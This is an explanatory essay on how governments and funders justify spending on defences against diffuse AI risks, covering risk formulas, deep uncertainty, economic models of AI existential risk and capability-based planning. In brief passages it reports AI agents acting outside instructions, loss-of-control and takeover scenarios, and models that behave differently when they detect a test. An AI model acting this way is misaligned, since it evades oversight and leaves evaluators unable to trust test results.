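# How Spending on Defences Against AI Risks Is Justified When the Threats Are Diffuse and Uncertain

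## Defensive spending and diffuse threats

Defensive spending on AI is money that governments, philanthropic funders and AI developers put into preventing, withstanding or recovering from AI-related harm. It excludes money for building stronger AI or weapons. The spending is hard to justify because many of the dangers are diffuse, meaning they have no single identified source, target, method or date. For example, a finance ministry might have £100 million and three bids for it. One would pay specialists to test new AI models for dangerous abilities, another would secure hospital computer networks, and the third would screen orders for synthetic DNA so that manufacturers can spot a customer who is assembling a dangerous pathogen. The ministry has to choose between them even though nobody has threatened the country and no intelligence report names an attacker.

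### What the money buys

Defensive measures come in five main kinds.

- Model evaluation means testing what an AI system can do and what it tends to do. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, describe a case from 2025: several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.
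- Safety research looks for ways to make AI systems behave as their operators intend. Work on the inner workings of models, which researchers still understand poorly, is an example.
- Cyber defence covers things like replacing outdated hospital computers and splitting a network into parts, so that an intruder in one ward's system can't reach the rest.
- Biological detection and countermeasures include sampling sewage for unfamiliar pathogens and stockpiling vaccines. DNA-order screening belongs here too, since it catches an attempt before there is a pathogen to find.
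- Incident response pays for the people who isolate a compromised network and restore its records, and for reporting systems that let others learn from the failure.

Spending on defence against AI is hard to separate from ordinary computer upgrades. Hospitals had bad computers long before anyone worried about AI. A government witness told a committee of the UK Parliament that about 28% of the British government's technology is outdated "legacy" equipment, which leaves it open to both attack and breakdown. Labelling the whole repair bill "AI defence" exaggerates a ministry's effort, but leaving it out entirely ignores a measure that would do real good against an AI-assisted attack. The sensible course is to count only the part spent because of AI, though that part can't be determined exactly.

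### Where the diffuseness comes from

People who misuse AI are the most familiar source of diffuse threats. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) argued in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* that AI would reduce the labour and skill an attack requires, allowing more people to attack more often and reach more targets. They also expected attacks to become harder to attribute. With more potential attackers, a list of named adversaries covers less of the danger, and with poor attribution, defenders may not know who carried out even a past attack. Part of this forecast has come true. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and state-linked attackers now use general-purpose AI in their operations. They leave open whether attackers or defenders benefit more, and they find it hard to judge how much the need for physical materials still hinders people who want biological weapons.

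An AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks with little human oversight, can also do damage that nobody asked for. In the most extreme scenarios, known as "loss of control", AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the abilities for this, but their evidence predates December 2025 and so does not cover the 2026 incidents with AI agents. The danger is diffuse because its source may be a product the government itself relies on, the harm may be a side effect of an ordinary task, and the timing may depend on when a developer releases its next model.

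Some failures happen without an attacker or a misbehaving agent. In July 2024 a faulty update from one security company, CrowdStrike, disabled computers around the world. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), which accompanies Britain's public list of the emergencies it plans for, cites that outage as the reason for a new entry called "digital resilience failure". Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the planners are considering a shutdown that affects emergency services, transport, border control and the financial system. They put its likelihood anywhere from 1% to more than 25%, a range that covers three of the five bands on their scale. AI could add to this kind of risk as organisations come to build on the same few models, because a hospital, a bank and a water company that all use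 one model would share its faults.

### Two formulas and a missing term

Security planners have two standard formulas for turning dangers into something they can rank. The narrower one is for deliberate attacks:

threat = capability combined with intent

The US Department of Homeland Security, or DHS (2010), in its *Risk Lexicon*, reserves "threat" in this sense for an adversary with both. A group that wants to poison a reservoir and doesn't know how is an adversary; it becomes a threat when it learns. The broader formula is:

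risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Here "threat" is the probability that somebody attempts an attack, "vulnerability" is the probability that the attempt succeeds, and "consequence" is the harm that follows. Planners estimate the probability of an attempt by judging capability and intent, so the narrow formula gives the threat term in the broad one.

DHS works through an example in which an attempt has a 5% chance of happening, the guards fail 10% of the time and the security equipment fails 30% of the time. Multiplying the three gives a 0.15% chance of a successful attack. If a successful attack paralysed a hospital system at a cost of £10 billion (an invented figure), the expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its cost, would be £15 million. But if nobody knows whether the chance of an attempt is 0.5% or 50%, the expected loss could be £1.5 million or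 £150 million, even though the guards, equipment and hospitals are the same.

The broad formula works well for floods. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) explains how it applies to a river. Historical records show how often high water occurs, engineers estimate the chance that the levee fails at that height, and past floods show how much the damage costs. Even in mature fields like this one, estimates are often uncertain by a factor of three to ten or more.

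The formula works much less well for terrorism. The National Research Council concluded that multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence is not an adequate way to calculate terrorist risk, because the terms depend on one another. An attacker who sees new guards at one building may choose the building next door, so reducing vulnerability in one place raises the threat in another. Cox (2008) likewise warned in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* that methods built on the formula can steer money away from where it would reduce risk most. In some of its grant programmes, the US emergency agency, FEMA, took the blunt step of halving the weight on threat, from 0.20 to 0.10, to rely less on guesses about attackers.

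Assessments of AI risk tend to omit the threat term. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed 17 assessments of AI risk to critical sectors such as energy and transport. Most of the responsible agencies had identified threats, vulnerabilities and the level of impact. All but one had left out how likely the harm was. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) have tried to do better for cyberattacks, with nine quantitative models that relate an AI system's benchmark scores to the help it gives an attacker. But benchmark scores are evidence about capability, and no comparable test exists for the intentions of unidentified people.

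Vulnerability is easier to estimate than threat, since a ministry can count its outdated hospital computers without knowing who might attack them. Consequence falls somewhere in between, because planners can estimate the cost of a week of cancelled operations fairly well, but their estimates for an engineered pandemic are very poor.

Intent is a workable concept when the danger comes from people. DHS defines it as "a state of mind or desire to achieve an objective", and analysts can look for it in what a group publishes or plans. Under the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), British officials score an attacker's intent, weigh it against the attacker's capability and the vulnerability of its targets, and estimate the percentage chance of an attack over two years. For accidents and storms, they use data and modelling to estimate the chance over five years and do not consider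 intent.

An AI system fits neither procedure. Philosophers dispute whether AI systems have mental states, and a finance ministry can't wait for them to settle it. Even if a model does have goals, it would be hard to forecast its behaviour from them, because the same model may act differently under other instructions or with other tools. Treating harm from AI as an accident doesn't quite work either. DHS distinguishes risks posed by people, who adapt to defences, from risks such as storms and technical faults, which don't. An AI agent can try another route when one is blocked, as a burglar would, even if nobody has shown that it wants to do harm.

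Instead of intent, evaluators can measure propensity, which is how readily an AI system does a harmful thing it is able to do. Propensity is a frequency, so in principle evaluators can count it, for example by putting a model a thousand times in a situation where cheating would give it an advantage and recording how often it cheats. But Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, so a low count may only show how the model behaves when it detects a test.

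| Source of harm | Threat | Vulnerability | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| River flood, for comparison | Frequency from historical records | Chance that the levee fails at a given water level | Costs of past floods |
| Human misuse of AI | Tests show some of the capability; intent unknown | Open to audit, for example by counting outdated systems | Fair estimates for familiar attacks, poor ones for pandemics |
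| AI system acting outside its instructions | Propensity in place of intent; test results may not carry over | Depends on the system's access and on human monitoring | Disputed |
| Failure of shared software | Few large cases to learn from | Depends on how many organisations use the same product | Some evidence from past outages |

### Known odds and deep uncertainty

A number may be missing because nobody has collected it, or because informed people could not agree on it however long they tried. The ministry's position is much worse in the second case. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where they aren't. The harder condition is now called deep uncertainty. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, one or more of three things: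 the model of how the system works, the probabilities to put into it, or how to value the possible outcomes.

*Deep Uncertainty* acknowledges that many analysts see no need to treat this as a special case. They think subjective probability is enough, provided the analyst checks how much the answer changes when the assumptions change. A subjective probability is a degree of belief, so a person can have one about an event that has never happened. On this view, the ministry should ask well-informed people for their best guesses and use those in the multiplication. Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel disagree. They argue that probabilities cannot capture uncertainty about the model's structure, or cases where experts cannot agree on the odds.

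The disagreement matters for the budget. Suppose one biologist puts the chance of an AI-assisted outbreak this decade at 0.1% and another puts it at 10%. The average is about 5%, which neither of them believes. If they differ because one has better data, averaging is acceptable until the other has it too. If they differ over whether written instructions can replace years of laboratory practice, the average hides what the ministry needs to find out. Much of the disagreement about AI seems to be of the second kind. Even the direction of the technology is in dispute. Bengio and colleagues present scenarios for 2030 that range from stagnation to accelerating progress.

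Some AI-related dangers are not deeply uncertain, however. Hospital managers have records of how often old machines break down and what an outage costs. The ministry's three bids therefore differ in how well the odds are known, and it would be a mistake to demand the same sort of number for each.

The UK Government plots acute emergencies such as floods and terrorist attacks on a grid of likelihood and impact, but it classes the evolving impact of AI as a "chronic" risk, alongside climate change, and assesses it by a separate method. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis (2026), the minister, replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that they were in a different document, the science and technology department's AI risk register. Leaving AI out of the grid is defensible, since an invented percentage would look as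 reliable as the one for flooding. But it means nobody can use the grid to compare a pound spent on AI defences with a pound spent on flood barriers.

### Two meanings of "capabilities"

The word "capabilities" can mean what an attacker or an AI system could do. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software in one competition. The word can also mean what a defender needs to be able to do, such as restoring a hospital's records within a day. The UK Government uses both meanings in the same guide, which describes AI capabilities that make cyberattacks faster and "core capabilities" such as national stockpiles and expert response teams. A minister who promises "capability-based" funding might therefore mean funding that starts once an AI system passes a test, or funding that continues until hospitals pass one. Because these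 would lead to different budgets, each use of the word needs to specify AI capabilities, attackers' capabilities or defenders' capabilities.

### Four answers to the ministry

Some people would have the ministry estimate the probability and cost of each harm, then fund the bids according to how much expected loss each removes. Others would tie the money to evidence of AI or attacker capabilities, and spend once tests show that a dangerous act is feasible, even if no one is known to intend it. A third group would buy whatever helps in many scenarios, such as hospital networks that recover quickly from an outage, whether a criminal, an AI agent or a bad update caused it. Others would hold most of the money back until the evidence is stronger. They argue that exaggerating threats does harm too, and that avoiding it is a "quiet success", a phrase from an NDU Press (2016) publication about foreign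 policy.

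## Spending in proportion to estimated risk

The most direct answer to the ministry is to put figures on each danger and use them to rank the bids. Suppose, with invented figures, that securing hospital networks would cut the chance of a £10 billion outage from 3% to 1%, and that screening DNA orders would cut the chance of a £500 billion outbreak from 0.10% to 0.07%. The outbreak has the larger expected loss, £500 million against £300 million, but securing the hospitals would reduce expected loss by £200 million and screening by £150 million. If the two bids cost the same, the hospital bid ranks first.

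The best argument for spending in proportion to estimated risk is that officials can't avoid judging the odds. If they turn down a £50 million measure that would halve the chance of a £10 billion loss, they are acting as if that chance were below 1%, even if none of them has thought about it. Writing the estimate down at least lets other people challenge it. Under this approach, the capabilities of attackers and AI systems matter only as evidence of how likely a harm is, and those of defenders only as evidence of how much spending would reduce it.

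### Putting a price on a small risk of death

Comparing money lost in an outage with deaths in an outbreak requires a common unit. Governments use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount of money they assign to preventing one death, on average, by slightly reducing many people's risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death. US agencies use figures of around $10 million when they write safety rules.

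Jones (2025), an economist at Stanford, applied that figure to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* He asks how much people alive today should pay to lower the chance that AI kills everyone, either because somebody uses it to design a virus or because a superintelligent system does it unprompted.

Jones starts with Covid, which cost the United States nearly 4% of GDP, mostly because people cut back their economic activity to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many AI researchers think the danger from AI is at least that large. In a survey of more than 2,500 of them, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. A comparable sum might therefore be reasonable for AI. Jones gives this argument limited weight and concedes that nobody has shown 4% was the right amount for Covid. He says little about another weakness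 in the comparison. People stayed at home because others were already dying, so their behaviour tells us little about what they would pay to prevent a danger that hasn't appeared yet.

His second calculation is better. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000), so the economy could not pay it in one year. But the payment protects decades of remaining life, and spread over 20 years it comes to $5,000 a year, or somewhat over 5% of GDP. This is a ceiling, because it assumes the money would remove the whole risk.

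### A formula for the share of GDP

To allow for money that removes only part of the risk, Jones builds a model in which a typical person divides income between consumption and safety. A single risk of extinction arrives at the end of a period, and spending during the period makes it smaller. The best split is the one at which the last dollar spent on safety does as much good as the last dollar consumed. That gives:

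s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Here s is the share of GDP spent on safety, so the left-hand side compares safety spending with everything else. The terms on the right have exact meanings:

- Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. A value of 0.01 means that 1% more spending would lower a 1% risk to 0.9999%.
- Risk is the probability of extinction that remains at that level of spending.
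- Value of life is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. With $10 million and US consumption of $56,000 per head, it is about 180.

In slides for an August 2025 talk, Jones used what he considered the smallest plausible numbers. The first row below shows his numbers, and the others change one number at a time.

| Case | Effectiveness | Risk | Value of life | Share of GDP |
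|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low values from the slides | 0.01 | 1% | 180 | about 1.8% |
| Risk ten times smaller | 0.01 | 0.1% | 180 | about 0.18% |
| Spending has no effect | 0 | 1% | 180 | 0 |

Because the formula multiplies its terms, overestimating effectiveness tenfold inflates the budget as much as overestimating the risk tenfold. If effectiveness is zero, the budget is zero even when the risk is 90%. Yet public argument about AI concentrates on the size of the risk, and Jones offers no measurement of effectiveness, saying only that 0.01 seems plausible.

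The fuller version of the model lets effectiveness change as spending grows. In its baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Jones reports that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. This falls to 8.3% if the risk is only 0.5%, or to 5.9% if spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk instead of half.

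Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, such as an extinction risk of 0% to 2% and a period of 5 to 20 years. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across the runs. In about 65% of them it was at least 1% of GDP, which for the US is more than $310 billion a year. In 33% it was zero, because the risk was tiny or the money had too little effect. Jones told Gilson (2026), who wrote about the work for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't name the correct sum but that it was far above current spending.

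The fuller model supports less spending on small risks than the quick formula does. With a risk of 0.1% and everything else at baseline, recommended spending is zero under the fuller model and 0.18% under the quick formula. The quick formula's fixed effectiveness figure implies that the first dollars spent are enormously productive. The fuller model limits how productive those dollars can be, and if they aren't worth their cost, no later ones are either.

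### A problem with the length of the period

The size of these results depends on how long the model's period lasts, and the model seems to mix up years and decades. A life worth $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. But spending in the baseline model lasts for a ten-year period, and a life is worth only about 18 decades of consumption. Using decades on both sides of the comparison reduces the 1.8% to 0.18% a year. Direct calculation gives the same result, since multiplying 0.01 by 1% by $10 million gives $1,000 per person, which is 1.8% of one year's consumption and has to last the full ten years.

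In the baseline case, spending a year's GDP costs about $85,000 per person and lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person. The spending therefore fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, yet optimal spending in the model is more than one and a half years' GDP over the decade.

For a ten-year period, correcting the units is equivalent to dividing the risk by ten. The 8.3% of GDP that Jones reports for a 0.5% risk would then apply to a 5% risk, and the fuller model would recommend no spending at his baseline risk of 1%. His claim that even a 1% risk justifies a very large budget is therefore much weaker than it looks, unless safety spending works better than he assumes. If the median researcher's estimate of 5% is right, large budgets would again be justified. A great deal of spending therefore depends on whether such survey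 answers deserve that much trust, which is a separate dispute.

The quick formula still supports a substantial sum after the correction. Using the GDP figure in Gilson's article, 0.18% is about $55 billion a year, the same order of magnitude as the $100 billion that Jones called "straightforward to justify" on his slides. But the sum depends entirely on the 0.01.

### Adding other people

All of these figures count only what a living person would pay to stay alive. Jones also tried a case with modest altruism, in which people care about one future population as large as today's. He values a future newborn's life at twice that of a 40-year-old, so the total value at stake triples. The baseline answer rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP, and the average across the random runs rises from 8.1% to 18.4%. The increase is more informative than the levels, which still have the problem with the period.

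A later extension of the model uses foreign aid to estimate how much governments value the lives of strangers abroad. Governments already give up some consumption to save these people, and preventing extinction would save them too. If governments care about them as much as their life-saving aid budgets imply, the quick formula's result rises from 1.8% to about 4%. This argument is well suited to finance ministries because they need only be consistent with what they already do, though it is weaker in countries that are cutting their aid.

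### Objections from a fellow economist

The NBER, the main network of academic economists in the United States, invited Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to respond to the paper at a 2025 meeting. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari (2025) praised the paper as bold and argued that economists shouldn't abandon important problems for lack of data, but he questioned almost every part of its framework.

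He pointed out that Covid deaths were plainly attributable to the disease and the costs of responding were well defined, whereas it is less clear what an investment in AI safety would even consist of. He suggested climate change as another comparison. Its trends are more predictable and its disasters more concrete, and the United States spends roughly 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on it. Anyone who wants to spend 8% of GDP on AI safety should explain why it warrants about ten times what the country spends on a better-understood danger.

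Lashkari also doubted that safety spending and AI development are separate choices. In the model, people buy safety and AI arrives regardless, but most of the proposals he looked at for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. If a safety measure delays a useful AI model by a year, the lost benefits count against the measure, even though they won't appear in any safety budget. Research meant to make systems safer can also make them more useful and speed up their adoption.

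He also points out that the model uses a single probability, while people who distrust their probabilities may prefer to plan for the worst one they consider plausible. That is a reason to spend more if they doubt only the size of the risk. If they also doubt whether the spending works, the worst plausible case may be one in which the money achieves nothing. His other point is that in the model, people decide only once, whereas in practice they learn about the danger as they adopt the technology. A ministry that can revise its budget every year doesn't need to settle on a share of GDP for the decade.

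### How much risk is worth taking for growth

Jones takes the arrival of AI as given, whereas Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask whether a society should accept the risk at all. They imagine a benevolent planner choosing between ordinary growth of 1.75% a year and "transformative AI", which does all economically valuable work better than people. Transformative AI might raise growth to 30% a year, but it might also take control and cause human extinction. The probability of that outcome is informally called "p(doom)".

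They break the probability into steps:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Transformative AI arrives with probability p₁ and, if it arrives, takes over with probability p₂. Its goals are wrong from the start with probability p₃. If they are right at first, p₄ is the probability that they later go wrong and nobody can correct them. Setting all four at 50%, as someone with no knowledge of the risks might, gives a p(doom) of about 19%. Growiec and Prettner stress that their own values for the four probabilities are illustrative because, to their knowledge, nobody has asked experts to estimate them.

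The planner is indifferent when the value of the AI future, multiplied by the chance of surviving to enjoy it, equals the value of the future without AI. Growiec and Prettner find that, with 30% growth, future welfare discounted at 3% a year and a risk aversion of 1.5, which they consider realistic, the planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of up to 0.28%. Risk aversion measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The planner would accept a risk of up to 45% if risk aversion were 1, but only about 0.001% if it were 2. When risk aversion is above 1, consumption can make life only so good, so even great wealth can't compensate for much risk of extinction.

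Changing one parameter moves the answer from 45% to 0.001%, so that parameter alone can't determine a budget. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge this sensitivity and warn that economists estimate risk aversion from individual behaviour, which may not indicate how a society should treat a threat to everyone.

They then suppose that nobody can stop AI and ask what the planner would pay to make it safe. With a risk aversion of 1, which they regard as conservative, they find that avoiding a 10% chance of immediate extinction is worth 87.5% of consumption every year, forever. The share is so large because consumption grows 30% a year. At that rate it multiplies eightfold in about seven years, so a society that gave up seven-eighths of its consumption would lag only about seven years behind where it would otherwise have been. If the risks were much smaller, with a 1% chance of immediate extinction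 and a further 1% chance 50 years later, the planner would still give up at least 10% of consumption.

Growiec and Prettner estimate what it would be worth paying to eliminate the risk completely. Their model has no term for how much safety a given sum buys, so their figures don't quite establish their conclusion that the world underinvests colossally in AI safety. If no amount of money can eliminate the risk, the 87.5% can't be used as a spending target.

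Another objection concerns the size of the harm. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) points out that work of this kind assumes a superintelligence with the wrong goals would harm people, without an analysis of the incentives it would have to harm or help them. Multiplying the probability of misaligned AI by $10 million a life therefore assumes that misaligned AI would kill people, which needs its own argument.

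### Comparing AI safety with the military

In *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, an open letter to policymakers, Lee tries to avoid these models by comparing a US military budget of about $800 billion with about $0.1 billion in AI safety funding. The smaller figure comes from the low end of a 2023 estimate and covers worldwide funding, so the gap for the United States alone would be even wider. Lee argues that a government that spends 8,000 times less on AI safety than on its military must believe the risk is 8,000 times smaller.

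The letter supposes that the danger the military guards against is equivalent to at most an 8% chance, by 2100, of a catastrophe that kills one person in ten. Dividing by 8,000 gives 0.001% for AI. The forecasters Lee cites gave much higher estimates. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of predicting world events, gave 2.1%, and AI experts gave between 5% and 12%. A policymaker who thought there was a 0.05% chance of coming round to a 2% estimate would already put the risk at 0.001%, so anyone who holds to that figure has to be 99.95% sure that the forecasters are wrong.

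This argument works well against a minister who says that the risk is real and then funds almost nothing, but it goes wrong in moving from risks to budgets. Several readers replied that budgets should follow what additional spending achieves (its marginal effectiveness), not the size of the danger. If it takes £10 million to halve one risk and £1 billion to halve another of the same size, there is no reason to spend equally on both. Jones's formula has the same implication, because it multiplies risk by effectiveness. Lee states in a footnote that the letter assumes similar marginal effectiveness for military and AI spending, but that assumption is what is in dispute.

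One reader objected by asking what the money would buy. Armies know how to spend more because they can order more of what they have and develop better versions, but AI safety has no comparable list of things to buy. The reader argued that "concrete plans translate into a budget" and that a large danger with no plan does not.

Lee answered by imagining a country with a large army whose enemies are building drone swarms that can cheaply destroy its tanks and aircraft carriers. The country's experts disagree about how to respond, and every defence they have tested has failed. Lee argues that not knowing what to buy is no reason to slash the military budget, and that the country should spend a similar amount exploring every possibility. Lee also calculates that if AI safety spending has a 50% chance of working about as well as spending on familiar risks, and a 50% chance of doing nothing, it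 is half as effective on average. That might justify a budget half the size, but not one thousands of times smaller.

The reader wasn't persuaded, and replied that the country in the story has no solution but is still told to pay for one. Lee is right that not knowing the answer is a reason to pay for research. Early biologists, an example used in the letter's defence, had no idea what modern medicine would look like, and their work was still worth doing. However, the army in the story already has engineers, laboratories and test ranges, and it can see at once when a defence fails. AI safety has fewer of these, and nobody can yet test a defence against superintelligence on a real one. The drone story supports an experimental programme that grows as people find things worth funding, but not a budget anywhere near the military's.

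When pressed for specifics, Lee proposed better network security at AI companies, research grants, public education and a reserve fund for an emergency shutdown. A finance ministry could estimate and compare the costs of these measures, so they are more useful to it than the 8,000-fold ratio.

### Using the rules governments already have

The strongest version of the estimate-based approach judges one measure at a time. In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2024) argue that governments would spend far more on preventing catastrophes if they applied their ordinary cost-benefit rules. They contrast this approach with longtermism, the view that the long-run future matters enormously to what we should do now. Longtermists often argue that extinction would be terrible chiefly because it would prevent vast numbers of future lives. Shulman and Thornley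 think this argument would justify too much, because it would have governments demand extreme sacrifices from living people for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters would never accept.

Their own argument needs only living people. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion, and mostly borrow published estimates of its likelihood. The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk over a century at 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics. They add his 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Treating these as independent gives:

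1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17% per century

At a constant rate, that is about 1.85% per decade. A catastrophe of this size would kill at least five in nine people, so Shulman and Thornley conclude that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one over the next ten years. This is around ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. By the same figures, AI alone accounts for a little under 0.6%.

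Suppose a package of measures cut the 1% risk by a tenth. Each person's risk of death would fall by 0.1 percentage points, worth $10,000 at $10 million a life. Across some 340 million Americans, that is worth about $3.4 trillion, so the package could cost hundreds of billions and still pass easily. Unlike Jones's share of GDP, the test applies to specific things a government can buy, and a measure that reduces the risk too little fails however frightening the threat. Shulman and Thornley's list for pandemics includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the most dangerous families of virus, safer laboratories and tools for recognising engineered pathogens.

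The calculation assumes a constant risk per decade, which is convenient but may be wrong, since the dangerous period for AI could come later. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge this and describe the AI figures as the most speculative of the three. They argue that the estimates don't have to be accurate, because the spending is often justified as long as the risk exceeds some low value.

### Break-even analysis

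Break-even analysis turns that defence into a procedure. Officials who can't agree how likely a disaster is can still work out how much a measure would have to reduce its likelihood in order to be worth the cost:

required cut in probability = cost of the measure ÷ loss if the disaster happens

Suppose a measure costs £120 million and the loss it guards against would be £10 billion. The cost is 1.2% of the loss, so the measure repays its cost if it lowers the chance of the loss by 1.2 percentage points over its whole life, for instance from 3% to 1.8%. If the equipment lasts ten years, that is only about 0.12 percentage points a year.

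The ministry can use this even when it has no idea who might attack. In the earlier example of the paralysed hospital system, the chance of a successful attack was 0.15%. At that figure, a £120 million measure can't break even, because removing the entire risk would save only £15 million on average. If attempts are ten times more likely, the chance of a successful attack is 1.5%, and the measure has to eliminate four-fifths of the risk to break even. Officials who can't say which figure is nearer the truth may still agree that no measure on offer would eliminate that much, in which case they can reject the bid without deciding between the figures.

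The method becomes less useful as the possible loss grows. If each life is valued at $10 million, a $100 million programme has to prevent ten deaths on average to break even. For a pandemic that would kill a million people, that means lowering its chance by 1 in 100,000. Almost any sensible precaution might do that, but no one could check whether it had. If two bidders both claimed that their programmes met this threshold, the ministry could not tell which one was wasting the money.

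## Whether defence planners should start from threats or capabilities

A ministry that can't check how far a programme lowers the risk of a pandemic needs some other way to decide what to buy. Military planners had a similar problem after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, because the Pentagon had built its budgets around that enemy. Some of them proposed capability-based planning, which starts from what any attacker might be able to do and gives less attention to who might attack. The alternative, threat-based planning, starts from named adversaries or specified attacks.

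Capability-based planning involves both senses of "capability", because planners begin with attackers' capabilities and work out from them which capabilities the defenders need.

### Planning without the Soviet Union

For nearly forty years, starting in the 1960s, American defence secretaries chose one or two very demanding wars and bought the forces to fight them. The main statement of the alternative, capabilities-based planning, is Davis's 2002 study for the research institute RAND, *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation*. It describes the old method as a useful trick. The secretaries knew they would use their forces in wars quite unlike the planned ones, but the Soviet Union was such a large and varied danger, on land, at sea, in the air and in space, that preparing for it prepared them for most other things.

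In the 1990s the Pentagon replaced the Soviet Union in its planning with two hypothetical wars, against Iraq and North Korea. Planning around specific enemies no longer worked, because these enemies tested fewer of the defenders' capabilities. A scenario can also be hard in one way and easy in another. For example, an enemy that has to assemble a huge army gives plenty of warning, so a plan built around that enemy shows little about how the defenders would cope with a sudden attack.

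The Department of Defense's *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* (2001) made capability-based planning official policy. The department reasoned that it could not know which country or group would threaten the United States decades later, but could anticipate the capabilities such an enemy might use. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, wrote in the foreword that planners would focus more on how an adversary might fight than on who it would be or where the war would happen. Officials had largely finished the review before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Rumsfeld thought the attacks confirmed its direction.

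### From starting point to budget line

*Defense Governance and Management* (Taliaferro, Gonzalez et al., 2019), a guide from the Institute for Defense Analyses, gives planners the same three tasks whether they start from threats or capabilities. They have to work out how much force the country needs to keep risk at an acceptable level, organise it into units with the right resources, and persuade the legislature that the force is worth the money.

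Under threat-based planning, defence planners pick the main adversary, describe one or a few likely wars with it, and calculate the forces needed to win. The cost of those forces becomes the budget request. Taliaferro and colleagues point out the unwritten assumption that forces able to defeat a few well-understood enemies will also cope with lesser ones.

Capability-based planning takes longer. In Davis's version it goes roughly like this:

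1. Planners list a wide range of plausible worries, some involving named enemies and some not.
2. For each worry, they vary the circumstances, such as the amount of warning, the enemy's strategy and the help available from allies.
3. Leaders decide what the defenders must be able to do, and how well. Davis stresses that this is a decision, because nobody can deduce it from intelligence reports.
4. Planners design several ways of meeting the standard and test each one across the whole range of circumstances.
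5. Leaders choose among the options within a limited budget.

The second step makes the method laborious. Davis illustrates it with the task of stopping an invading army within 100 kilometres. Success depends on the army's speed, the number of vehicles the defenders must destroy, the days they lose to enemy air defences, the number of aircraft and other weapons they have at the start, and how many vehicles each can destroy in a day. The defenders succeed only when several of these factors are favourable at once. Planners who tested only a scenario in which the army moves at 35 kilometres a day would not see how badly the same defence performs at 70.

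For the last step, Davis offers a scorecard with invented figures. Each option is scored out of ten on four criteria, including performance in two classes of conflict. A package of small bombs raises the overall score from 5.0 to 6.2 for $50 million, while a large package of command and surveillance equipment raises it to 7.0 for $2 billion. The bombs rank first because they achieve more per dollar. However, Davis mistakenly divides each option's whole score, including the 5.0 that existing forces already earn, by its cost, so a useless purchase costing $10 million would top the list. Dividing only the improvement by the cost fixes this and doesn't change the order of the two packages.

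The scorecard has no column for probability, but it gives one class of conflict twice the weight of the other. It is hard to see how anyone could choose those weights without some view of how likely each kind of war is.

Davis also distrusts probabilities because American readiness makes some wars unlikely. A planner who sees a low probability and cuts the forces may bring the danger back. The same could happen with hospitals if extortionists leave them alone because the hospitals recover quickly and don't pay. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to spend in proportion to estimated risk. In principle, planners could estimate how likely an attack would be without the defence, but nobody can observe that while the defence is in place.

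### A hospital network planned both ways

Suppose officials have to turn the hospital bid into a plan. They know of a ransomware group that has attacked hospitals in neighbouring countries, scrambling their files and demanding payment to restore them. They also worry about attackers who can find flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. AI may give more people that ability. The details and costs below are invented.

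| Step | Plan for the named group | Plan for any attacker able to find unknown flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Police reports on how the group works | A list of what intruders could do once past any one program |
| Scenarios | A fake email, a stolen password, ten days of exploring the network, then scrambled files at a weekend | Dozens of cases with different entry points, amounts of warning and numbers of hospitals hit |
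| What defenders must be able to do | Make stolen passwords useless and spot the group within ten days | Keep emergency care running without any one system and restore records within 24 hours |
| Purchases | Login devices, email filters, weekend monitoring | Divided networks, offline backups, staff who rehearse working on paper |
| Test | Hired hackers copy the group's methods | Staff disconnect a system without warning and time the recovery |
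| Budget line | £15 million | £60 million |

If the group attacks in the expected way, the £15 million plan is the better buy because it stops the attack early, whereas the £60 million plan limits the damage after the intruders get in. But if the group buys an unknown flaw from somebody else, it no longer needs a stolen password. The login devices then do little to stop the attack, though the weekend monitoring might still detect it.

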